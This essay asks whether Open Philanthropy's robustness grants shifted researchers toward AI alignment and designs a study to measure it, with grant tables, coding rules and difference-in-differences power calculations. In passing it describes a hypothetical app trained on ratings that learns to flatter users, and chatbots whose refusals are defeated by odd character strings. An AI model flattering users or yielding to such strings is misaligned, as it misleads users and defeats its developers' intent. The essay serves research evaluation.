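# Whether philanthropic grants moved robustness researchers toward AI alignment

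## Who funded robustness researchers, and what did they hope would change?

Starting in 2015, a few philanthropic funders who worried about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence paid university researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Part of the money went to research on robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone deliberately alters them. The funders worried more about systems far more capable than those of the day. Alignment research addresses that worry most directly, because it tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Hardly any professors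 worked on alignment in 2015, whereas robustness was about to become a large and respectable academic subject. Did the grants bring robustness researchers and their students over to alignment, or did they pay for papers that would have appeared anyway?

### Adversarial examples, robustness and alignment

Suppose a phone app identifies mushrooms from photographs. Someone alters the pixels in a photo of a death cap too slightly for a person to notice, and the app now labels the mushroom edible. The altered photo is an adversarial example. Open Philanthropy has defined such examples as "inputs optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes". Optimization matters because random changes rarely fool a good model. An attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error, and repeats, keeping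 the total change too small to see.

A common defense, adversarial training, uses the same procedure. At each step of training, the developer finds the worst permitted alteration of a picture, then adjusts the model to classify the altered picture correctly. Formally, the developer looks for the model settings θ that minimize the average, over all training pictures, of the largest error L(θ, x + δ, y) that an alteration δ no bigger than a limit ε can cause, where x is the original picture and y is its correct label.

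Robustness also covers failures with no attacker. If the app was trained on daylight photographs of German woods, its answers get worse when a forager opens it at dusk in Oregon. Researchers call the ability to cope with such a change out-of-distribution generalization. Brendel Lab, a machine vision group in Tübingen, traces both kinds of failure to shortcut learning, in which a network picks up whatever statistical pattern is enough for the task and never learns the causal structure behind it. If the edible mushrooms in the training photographs mostly lay on kitchen tables, an app could score very well by detecting tables.

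An alignment failure could occur if the developer added a chat window to the app and trained its replies on users' ratings. Foragers rate confident good news highly, so the app would learn to reassure them. It would do so even with a clear photograph and no attacker, and as dependably in Oregon as in Germany. Anyone who wants to count robustness research as alignment research has to deal with this case, in which the app is robust but does the wrong thing. The best reply is that the two failures have the same cause, since the app that looks for tables and the app that flatters have both learned a stand-in for what the developer wanted. That makes robustness research relevant to alignment, though the two are still different.

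### Why robustness looked like a way into safety

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, started a grants program for "keeping AI robust and beneficial" (*$11M AI safety research program launched*), a slogan that covered both robustness and alignment. One recipient was Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who proposed to study "unknown unknowns", the aspects of a situation that a system's designers never anticipated. His algorithms would detect unexpected changes in the world, account for gaps in their knowledge when planning, and ask humans for help. They would first make sure that an action avoided unsafe outcomes and only then look for the most useful one. Stefano Ermon of Stanford objected that existing reasoning methods lacked worst-case guarantees, so nobody could rule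 out catastrophic failures, and he proposed methods that would supply certificates of accuracy. These are ordinary robustness problems that would also be familiar to a reader worried about much more powerful systems.

Robustness researchers and people worried about AI catastrophes shared an interest in the worst case. Researchers who study adversarial examples assume an opponent and look for the most damaging input, and people who fear a rare catastrophe from a powerful system are also not much reassured by good average performance. Open Philanthropy reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues for $2,351 of technology costs in a study of robustness to unforeseen adversaries because it believed the work would speed progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness". In May 2021 the organizers of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, wrote that security researchers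 had studied worst-case attacks, while safety researchers had studied constraints that a system must satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. The workshop was meant to bring the two together.

Robustness also had a practical attraction for philanthropists, because it already had professors, doctoral students and public money. CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* lists a public award to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that ran from August 2018 to July 2021. According to UMIACS's *Feizi Funded by NIST to Develop Standard Evaluations of ML Robustness* (2020), NIST, the American standards agency, gave Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland $387,000 over two years to develop metrics for defenses against adversarial attacks. Tenured experts on how models break were easier to find in those years than tenured experts on alignment,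 of whom there were very few.

The public awards also show how loosely people used the word "safety". The MIT project concerned "safety-sensitive or even security-critical" uses, and its examples came from health care, finance and commuting. A robustness researcher could therefore honestly describe the work as safety research without sharing the philanthropic funders' fear of a system that escapes human control.

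### Three streams of money

The Future of Life Institute's program grew out of an open letter of January 2015 that called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million. The institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, for up to three years, and to keep another $4 million for the areas that later looked most promising. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the first round as $6.5 million.

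Only a minority of the projects in that round were about robustness. About a fifth of the planned money, $1.5 million, was for a strategic research center under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Other recipients worked on legal liability, moral judgment in machines or the economic effects of AI. Some had proposed alignment projects. Paul Christiano wanted to study systems that act as a human operator would have if consulted, and Owain Evans wanted algorithms that learn human preferences from choices that are often irrational. Both were already working on alignment when they applied, so they can't be counted as robustness researchers whom the grant moved to alignment.

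Open Philanthropy, which had co-funded the 2015 program with Musk, later funded researchers directly. From 2018 to 2022, it supported doctoral students through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. It said it wanted to back "a small group of promising researchers" and foster a community among them.

The funder also made grants to professors. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, which reproduces the funder's description, lists a three-year grant of $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt to fund students in robustness, value learning (getting a model to learn what people want) and related areas. The 2015 program had already recommended $88,050 for a summer program in applied rationality, listed under Steinhardt's name at Stanford.

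Universities received a cluster of grants specifically for robustness research in 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates Robin Jia's grant to August 2021 in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The other months below come from Longterm Wiki.

| Researcher | University | Sum | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
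| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
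| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | May 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | October 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
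| Total | | $5,374,413 | | |

Madry's grant makes up more than a quarter of the total. Just over half, $2.72 million, went to five established professors (Madry, Wagner, Song, Hein and Kolter), and the rest went to seven people early in their careers. The grant size that recurs is $330,000 over three years, or $110,000 a year. After overheads, that pays for roughly one doctoral student or postdoc at an American university. This is a modest inducement for a professor with a large group and several sponsors, but for someone setting up a first laboratory it may determine what the first student works on.

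The total leaves out some related grants. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy followed Raghunathan's postdoctoral grant with $343,235 for research at Carnegie Mellon. Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research* records another $150,000, in January 2021, for a non-university group whose plans included a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning.

### Stated aims and attributed ones

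Open Philanthropy described every grant in the table in nearly the same words, as support for a named person's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". For Brendel it wrote only "robustness", and for Jia it added out-of-distribution generalization. The descriptions may be so spare partly because university staff reviewed many of them before publication. Taken literally, the aim is better robustness research and, through it, safer AI. Open Philanthropy filed the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so its own reason for paying is clear enough. But nothing in the shared wording required researchers to change subject, and they could fulfill it completely without writing about alignment.

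In the same year, Open Philanthropy granted Percy Liang's group at Stanford $1.5 million over three years for work on "AI safety and alignment". According to the grant description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, it hoped for faster technical progress and "a pipeline for younger researchers" in the subject. Open Philanthropy could therefore state a hope about people in a grant description. It may have had no such hope for the robustness grants, or it may have hoped to change a professor's mind but thought it tactless to say so on a page that the university would review.

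The ICLR workshop is better evidence that Open Philanthropy hoped for more than improved robustness. Open Philanthropy gave it $3,000 to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. ICLR's *Call for Papers* invited work on "Futuristic concerns about AI safety" alongside conventional subjects such as formal verification, and offered a $1,000 best-paper prize funded by Open Philanthropy. ICLR lists Madry, Wagner, Kolter and Raghunathan among the speakers, along with Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy, who had investigated many of the robustness grants. A funder interested only in better defenses against doctored images would have had little reason to sponsor this mix. However, the grant was tiny, and many academic workshops bring communities together without trying to change what anyone works on.

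Other funders in the same circle did write about changing researchers' views. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a grantmaker from the effective altruism movement argued that a new academic laboratory for AI safety would attract promising junior researchers and shift "the thinking of more senior researchers". It is reasonable to infer that Open Philanthropy had the same hope for its robustness grants, but a different funder's comments on a different grant do not confirm it. It would therefore be unfair to judge the robustness grants a failure solely because Madry or Wagner did not become an alignment researcher.

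Open Philanthropy's general strategy is consistent with this. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall that in 2016 the organization saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years, and was deeply unsure what would help. It therefore supported academic research, new institutions and "talent pipelines". It gave grantees considerable freedom and funded many who disagreed about what the risks were, which Berger and Oehlsen regard as a strength. A funder with that policy may well want professors to adopt its concerns, but it has not made this a condition of funding.

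### Four changes a funder might want

The simplest change would be a new research topic, as when a professor who used to publish on doctored images starts to publish on whether language models do what their users intend. Even this change can be hard to interpret, because robustness research now includes work on language models. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant* describes a recent grant from Coefficient Giving for defending language models against prompts that get round their safeguards, and Berger and Oehlsen list adversarial robustness among the ways to keep users from dangerous capabilities. A researcher who switches from altered images to altered prompts has followed the technology, but may not have moved any closer to alignment.

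Researchers' motives can change even when their topic doesn't. A professor might keep working on adversarial training, for example, but start choosing problems with catastrophic failures in mind. Outsiders can learn of this change only from the professor's public statements, and people who take a funder's money have some incentive to describe their work in the funder's terms.

A professor who never writes an alignment paper might still train three students who go on to work only on alignment. Open Philanthropy seems to have cared about this kind of influence, judging by the Liang and Steinhardt grants. Counting the professor's own papers would miss it if the students took up alignment only after they had left.

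The hardest change to trace is whether the grants made worrying about advanced AI more respectable. In 2015, a doctoral student who proposed a thesis on its dangers risked looking eccentric. That risk falls when well-known professors accept money labeled for the topic and speak at a workshop that welcomes "futuristic concerns", even for students at universities that never received a grant. This would be a real achievement for the funders, but it would also make funded and unfunded researchers harder to compare, because the grants would have changed the behavior of both.

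## How could a shift toward alignment be defined and measured?

No published study seems to have compared these grantees' work before and after funding with the work of similar researchers who got no grant. Such a study wouldn't cost much, because papers, grants and job moves are mostly public. But its result would depend heavily on the definition of alignment work and on the choice of comparison group used to estimate what the grantees would have done without the money.

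### Topic, motive, job and persistence

Whether a researcher moved toward alignment can depend on whether the definition is based on her paper topics, her reasons for choosing them, her students' careers, or her work after the grant ends. For example, a hypothetical professor wins a three-year robustness grant in 2021. By 2024, a third of her papers are about whether chatbots flatter their users, which she considers a problem because flattery annoys paying customers. One of her students joins an AI company. When the grant runs out, she goes back to image classifiers.

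The natural measure of a change in topic is the topic share, the fraction of a researcher's papers in a period that coders classify as alignment work. This researcher's share rose from zero to a third and then fell back to zero, while her stated motive stayed the same. A colleague might do the reverse, continuing to write about image classifiers but opening every paper with a paragraph about catastrophic risk. A study therefore has to record topic and motive separately, taking the topic from what researchers did and the motive from the reasons they give in papers, talks and interviews. A remark made to undergraduates is better evidence of motive than the same remark in a report to a funder.

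The student's new job is hard to interpret, because people at AI companies do many kinds of work and a job title containing "safety" doesn't show what the person believes. The study should record only the employer, the role, the dates and any public description of the duties. Jobs can also distort the topic share. Someone who leaves a university to do alignment work full time at a company may publish less, so the paper counts could miss the kind of shift the funder wanted.

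Measuring whether a shift lasts requires data from after the grant has ended. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared the research focus of 10,475 British grant recipients before, during and after their grants, and found that recipients tended to drift back toward their earlier focus once the funding stopped. A study with only a "before" and an "after" would have missed this. The three-year robustness grants of 2021 ended in 2024. Papers begun after that started to appear around 2025, so at most two years of them are available at the end of 2026.

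### Where alignment begins

Researchers disagree about what counts as "safety". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning against cyberattacks. Under this scheme, a robustness researcher already works on safety but can still move to alignment, which the paper describes as building models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify values.

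But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that alignment depends on robustness. Suppose a developer trains one network to score how good an outcome is for people, then trains a second system to get high scores. The second system will tend to land on outcomes that the scorer wrongly rates as excellent, in much the same way that an attacker finds adversarial examples. They therefore want learned scoring functions to be adversarially robust. A paper on that problem belongs under both headings. (One of the co-authors is Jacob Steinhardt, himself an Open Philanthropy grantee, so their scheme would be a slightly awkward yardstick for judging grantees.)

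Paul Christiano, who received one of the 2015 grants, gives a much narrower definition. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys you apples because it wrongly believes you like them is still aligned. By this standard, most robustness research falls outside alignment. When the mushroom app calls a doctored photo of a death cap edible, it has made a mistake about mushrooms, which can be explained without assuming that it had the wrong goal. Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine.

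At the other extreme, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". The topics it counts include adversarial examples, explainability, bias and alignment. It usually leaves out research agendas, so it might not count *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. ETO warns that its definition is deliberately broad and its figures are estimates. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, is at least as inclusive. It treats AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety, and one of the four clusters of terms it finds in the literature is mostly about classification.

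Under a definition as broad as ETO's, most of the professors who received robustness grants in 2021 would have had a topic share near 100% before the first payment, leaving almost no room for a grant to raise it. Under Christiano's definition, many would have started near zero. Because the definition can determine the result, researchers should choose one before they begin the study and publish it.

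Papers on language models' resistance to misuse are the hardest to classify. For example, a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with poisons, but a user gets it to comply by adding an odd string of characters. This is a robustness failure because the user altered the input on purpose, and it is also an alignment failure because the developer intended a refusal. Christiano's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on whose wishes count, and the chatbot did what the user wanted but not what the developer wanted.

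### A coding rule that catches relabelling

Researchers can describe the same kind of work in new terms without changing the problems they study. A search of abstracts for the word "alignment" will count this relabelling as a shift. It would be better for coders to decide what each paper is about before they see how its authors label it.

Someone outside the coding team would first remove each paper's title, abstract, introduction, conclusion, authors' names and acknowledgments. The coders would then use only the methods and results to decide what failure the experiment measures or the theorem rules out. They would choose "robustness" if everyone agrees on the correct output and the model fails to produce it because the input is altered or unfamiliar. They would choose "alignment" if the model could fail on ordinary inputs because it has learned to pursue something other than what its developers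 or users intended, or if the method teaches the model that intention or checks for it. They would choose "both" if the experiment needed both parts, and "neither" for everything else. As in ETO's rule, the paper's main subject would have to qualify, so a closing page on societal impact wouldn't be enough.

Only then would the coders read the missing parts and record the label and the motive that the authors give. Relabelling shows up as a change in the label while the problem stays put. Some invented papers by one researcher illustrate the rule:

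| Invented paper | Problem, from methods and results | Authors' own label | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: defending an image classifier against altered pixels | Robustness | Robustness | Starting point |
| 2024: a refinement of that defense, presented as a step toward aligned AI | Robustness | Alignment | Relabelling |
| 2024: finding strings of characters that defeat a chatbot's refusals | Both | Alignment | Overlap |
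| 2024: measuring how often a chatbot trained on users' ratings flatters them | Alignment | Reliability | Change of problem |

The last row matters as much as the second, because a word search would miss a professor who takes up the alignment community's problems but dislikes its vocabulary. To account for the overlap papers, the study should report the topic share twice, once counting only papers coded "alignment" and once adding those coded "both". If the grants seem to have worked by the broad count but not by the narrow one, they mostly moved people into research on the misuse of language models.

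Two people should code every paper without knowing who had funding. Complete blinding is impossible, because experts will recognize some papers from the experiments, and a topic such as chatbots shows that a paper was written after 2017. Coders from a neighboring field would recognize fewer papers. The two should also work independently, so that the study can report how far their agreement exceeds chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. If each coder labels 20% of papers as alignment, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.69.

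Hand coding can be inconsistent even when careful people do it. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) read samples of titles and abstracts to estimate what proportion of the papers in several groups were relevant to safety. For one group, on robots and other systems that learn from people, they give 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. The discrepancy may only be a slip, but a reader can't tell which figure is right.

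Classification errors that affect funded and unfunded researchers equally shrink the measured difference between them. If coders catch 80% of the real alignment papers and wrongly include 5% of the others, the measured difference is three quarters of the true one (0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75), so an effect of 8 percentage points would appear as 6. Errors that fall mainly on the funded group are much more serious because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. Relabelling is one such error, since grantees have an incentive to adopt the funder's terms.

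### Keywords, citations and embeddings

Most attempts to count safety research have relied on software for at least part of the sorting. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of AI ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety phrases it matched by its total number of matches, and scored authors in a similar way. The method requires few resources, and anyone can repeat it.

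Keyword searches have a weakness here, because the terms used in robustness research also appear in many other areas of AI. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found "safety", "robustness" and "reliability" scattered across AI research, whereas "interpretability" and "privacy" were concentrated in fewer areas. Toner and Acharya, who worked at the same think tank, left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use it in so many parts of machine learning. Keyword searches can also make researchers appear to have changed subject when they have only relabelled their work.

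A paper's citations are harder to make misleading than its title. If a researcher puts "alignment" in the title but mostly cites papers on adversarial examples, a map based on citations will probably still place the paper among them. Toner and Acharya used such a map, which groups papers linked by citations. They found 42 groups in which at least 5% of papers contained their keywords, then read titles and samples and kept eight. The largest of the robustness groups had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. This group would be a good baseline for checking whether the grantees' later papers stay in the same area.

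Alignment was harder to find on the map. The closest match was a set of groups on reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people, but Toner and Acharya suspected that much of this work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Another group mixed papers on AI safety itself with papers on the philosophy of intelligence and futurism. An update to the map replaced Toner and Acharya's original groups before they published, though each had a close successor. They also derived their categories partly from the example topics that Open Philanthropy listed for its own fellowship. This was harmless for their purpose, but it would make an evaluation of Open Philanthropy's grants circular, because the funder's own view of which topics were suitable would partly determine whether its grants were judged to have worked.

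Text embeddings turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between lists u and v is the cosine, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, used an older, related technique. They built a model from the titles and abstracts of Swedish scientists' papers that scores any text on 200 topics, then measured how close each paper was to the text of a funder's call for proposals. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, likewise measured how similar scientists' papers were to the topic of their grant.

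Applying that design to the robustness grants would produce backwards results, because the grant descriptions are about adversarial robustness. A professor who stayed in robustness would score as highly responsive, while one who took up alignment would appear to be drifting away from the grant. The reference text has to be a collection of alignment papers, chosen in advance by people with no connection to the funder. Similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Mancuso and Broström report effects in standard deviations, and few readers will know what 0.12 standard deviations amounts to in papers.

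Hand coding should therefore provide the main result, with citations and embeddings as separate checks. The work is manageable, since 24 researchers publishing ten papers a year each for eight years would produce 1,920 papers, which would take each coder about twelve working weeks at 15 minutes per paper. Language models could now do much of the reading if people check a sample. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to find and rerun analyses from more than a hundred economics papers, and assembled the collection in about two weeks on a laptop.

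### Assembling the record

The list of researchers should come from the grant records as they stood on the day of each award. Starting with people now known for alignment and tracing their grants back would leave out recipients who never moved into the field. The list should exclude anyone who worked mainly on alignment before the award. It should also separate professors, postdocs and doctoral students, since a student with no earlier papers has no baseline for measuring a shift.

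A publication database may split one person into two or merge two people into one. David Wagner of Berkeley, for example, shares his name with other researchers who publish. Mancuso and Broström matched names and universities to author numbers in the database Scopus and corrected the results by hand. They still found apparent careers of more than 55 years, some of which included papers by other people with the same name. With a dozen grantees, the safest check is to compare the database with each person's own list of publications.

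Machine learning papers often appear first as preprints and again months later at a conference. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, partly to avoid counting a paper twice. An alignment study that did the same would miss work that never went to a conference. It would be better to merge the versions of each paper and keep the earliest date, which is also closest to when the researchers chose the topic.

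Acknowledgments show which papers a grant helped to pay for. Anyone reading them needs a list of the funder's aliases, since the same money may appear under Open Philanthropy, Open Phil, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The papers that thank the funder are the ones most likely to fit its interests, so the count should also include the researchers' other papers.

RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that in Norway and Switzerland, papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, while the same researchers' work as a whole shifted much less. A study of robustness researchers should therefore cover everything a grantee publishes. It should also include a check of the acknowledgments in unfunded researchers' papers, because someone Open Philanthropy never funded may have had money from another safety funder.

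The coders' decisions then give a topic share for each person and year. The share will be undefined in some years because the person published no papers. Mancuso and Broström averaged over three years at a time and still had to fill about 14% of their values from neighboring years. The study should report numbers of papers as well as shares, because a professor who goes from 2 alignment papers out of 20 to 6 out of 60 has tripled her alignment output while her share has stayed at 10%.

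The last step is to choose a comparison group of researchers who did not receive the funding, to estimate what the grantees would have done without it. Before the award, the two groups should be similar in seniority, output, field and, most importantly, topic share in each year.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that the record is complete and gives the following numbers, which are invented:

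| Group | Topic share before | Topic share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 10% | 45% | +35 points |
| Unfunded | 8% | 35% | +27 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 10 points | +8 points |

A funder that looked only at its own grantees would see a rise of 35 points and be delighted. But similar people without grants rose by 27, so the estimate of what the money did is 8. This is a difference-in-differences: the change among funded researchers minus the change among the comparison group over the same years. The same calculation for many people and years takes the form of a regression:

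Y_it = a_i + l_t + b(Funded_i × After_t) + e_it

Y_it is the topic share of researcher i in year t. a_i is a constant for each researcher that accounts for lasting differences between people, such as one professor's long-standing interest in alignment. l_t is a constant for each year that accounts for changes affecting the whole field equally, such as the arrival of capable chatbots. Funded_i is 1 for grantees and 0 for the others, and After_t is 1 in the years after the award and 0 before it. Their product is 1 only for grantees after the award, so b is the extra change in their topic share, here 8 points. e_it is the remaining variation, including chance differences in which papers a researcher finished that year.

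The treatment effect, the change that the grant itself caused, equals b only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. This is the parallel-trends assumption, E[ΔY(0) | funded] = E[ΔY(0) | unfunded], where ΔY(0) is the change in a researcher's topic share without the grant and E is the average over the group. Nobody can observe ΔY(0) for the researchers who received the grant.

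The groups can start at different levels without biasing the estimate, but the way the funder chose whom to fund can bias it. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that if a funder chooses people based on certain facts, parallel trends can hold for every way of using those facts only if the facts don't predict how much people would have changed, on average, without funding. Past citations may well meet this condition, but signs that a professor is about to become interested in alignment do not. A good grantmaker at Open Philanthropy might have looked for those signs, in which case the 8 points would include a selection effect, a difference that arises because the funder chose people already inclined to move.

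This danger arises in practice. Ghanem and colleagues reexamined a job-training program whose effect had been reliably estimated by a randomized experiment. The simple difference-in-differences estimate differed from the experimental one by a large and statistically significant margin. Adjusting for the participants' characteristics brought it closer.

Researchers usually defend the assumption by showing that the groups moved in parallel before the treatment. Mancuso and Broström tested for this and for effects that appear before the call for proposals, and neither test revealed a problem. The first test would provide weaker evidence in a study of robustness researchers. If hardly anyone in either group published on alignment before 2021, both groups' rates of alignment publication would be flat and near zero, whether or not the funder had picked the people who were about to move into alignment.

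Comparing changes in percentage points also assumes that a field-wide rise would add equal points to both groups' shares rather than raise them in equal proportion, which may not be true. In the invented example, the unfunded researchers' share grew by a factor of about 4.4, from 8% to 35%. If the funded researchers' share had grown by the same factor, it would have reached nearly 44%. Measured against that figure, the grants' apparent effect shrinks from 8 points to little more than 1. Percentage points are easier to explain, but when the groups start at different levels, the study should report both comparisons. The difference between them is another reason to match researchers on their starting share.

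### Why rejected applicants would be the best comparison

Researchers whom the funder narrowly rejected are the comparison group that best addresses selection bias. They wanted the money, were willing to be associated with an AI safety funder, and were rated nearly as highly as the winners. Near the cutoff, a tired reviewer or a slightly smaller budget could have reversed the decision. If researchers just above and just below the cutoff later diverge, their prior inclinations are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

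Funders sometimes share their records of rejected applications. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave Mancuso and Broström all 1,234 applications to 21 of its competitions, including the 1,082 that failed. The Future of Life Institute must have turned down about 260 applicants in 2015, and if the reviewers' scores survive, researchers could compare applicants just above and below the cutoff. Open Philanthropy's robustness grants may be less suitable for this comparison, because there is no runner-up when a grantmaker simply approaches a professor.

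Rejected applicants have a serious drawback as a comparison group because applying may itself change people. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), the published version of the Swedish study, found that funded and rejected applicants moved toward the funder's topic at a similar rate, and that both moved more than scientists who hadn't applied. If writing a proposal starts people thinking about alignment, comparing funded with rejected applicants measures the effect of the money but misses the effect of the invitation to apply. Adding a group of non-applicants would help capture that effect, but it would also reintroduce the selection effect, since people choose whether to apply. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have definitively separated the effect of the invitation from the selection effect.

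### What twelve people can show

Twelve researchers appear in the list of robustness grants from 2021. Suppose the study finds a good match for each of them, and the change in topic share varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points. That much variation is plausible because, if each researcher publishes only ten papers in each period, chance differences in how many concern alignment would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points even among people with identical interests.

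The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is then √(30²/12 + 30²/12), or about 12 points. An estimate of 8 points would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −16 to +32. The data would be compatible with grants that moved researchers away from alignment, had no effect, or moved them strongly toward it.

For the study to detect it reliably, the true effect would have to be about 34 percentage points, or 2.8 times the standard error of 12.2. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to give the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. An effect of 34 points would mean that a grant program shifted about a third of its grantees' output to alignment. Most funders would be satisfied with a much smaller shift.

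If the true effect were 8 points, the study would get a significant result only about one time in ten. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 24 points, three times the true effect. Detecting an 8-point effect reliably would take around 220 people in each group. Adding more unfunded researchers helps only up to a point, because there are only twelve grantees. Even with an unlimited comparison group, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be about 24 points.

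*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* covers more than 10,000 targeted grants, yet the analysts still had to smooth their estimates because the data were so sparse. Data on the robustness grants would probably be sparse too, so a funder would learn almost nothing from a report of "no significant effect". A careful study would present its confidence interval as the main result.

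### Lags, shared students and different start dates

A grant awarded in February 2021 might pay for a student who arrives in September, spends a year learning the subject and publishes in 2023. Papers from the first year or so mostly reflect choices made before the award, and including them in the "after" period biases the estimate toward zero. Analysts can drop the award year and the next, or estimate a separate effect for each year since the award. In the Swedish data, the applicants' shift toward the call leveled off from about the third year. But relying on later papers moves the comparison into the years when much of the machine learning field was turning to language models, so the estimate depends even more on the assumption that both groups turned to them equally.

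Shared students can make the estimated effect of a grant too low. If a doctoral student has one funded adviser and one unfunded adviser, a single alignment paper raises the topic share of both, so part of the grant's effect appears in the comparison group. Evaluators could divide credit for each paper among its authors, or credit professors only with papers on which they are the senior author. They should also choose the comparison group from people who don't write with grantees.

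When both advisers have grants, the estimate may be unaffected, but its precision is overstated because the two professors' results are not fully independent. Suppose the twelve people in each group fall into four circles of three frequent co-authors, and changes within a circle have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6. The standard error rises from 12 to over 15 points, and the smallest reliably detectable effect rises from 34 to about 43. The study would also have only eight independent circles. Hull excluded analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters (independent groups after an adjustment for uneven size) because their results were likely to be unstable.

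When grants start in different years, an estimate of their effect can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a 2019 grant adds 10 points a year to one professor's topic share, and a 2022 grant adds 5 points a year to another's. Between 2022 and 2024, the first professor's share rises 20 points and the second's rises 10. The standard regression partly compares people who have just received grants with people who already had them. For this pair, that comparison would give the second grant an estimated effect of minus 10 points, even though both grants raised the professors' topic shares.

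Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing each grantee only with people who have no grant yet, or who never get one. Hull checked how much this matters by rerunning 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 12% to 15% of the comparisons, depending on the method, but much of that was noise. He put the probability that the standard method gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at between 0.7% and 2.4%. Standard errors were on average 40% larger than the standard regression's with one of the newer methods and 9% larger with the other, which would make the second better suited to a study this small. The robustness grants of 2021 all began within ten months, so with yearly data they count as a single start date. The fellowships have several start dates, because Open Philanthropy awarded them over five years.

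## How readily do scientists change topic when funding invites them to?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where public funders have long used money to steer researchers. It suggests that established scientists do change topic, but usually only slightly and at considerable expense. None of it concerns machine learning, so it gives only a rough idea of how large a shift to expect from the robustness grants.

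### The price of a small change of direction

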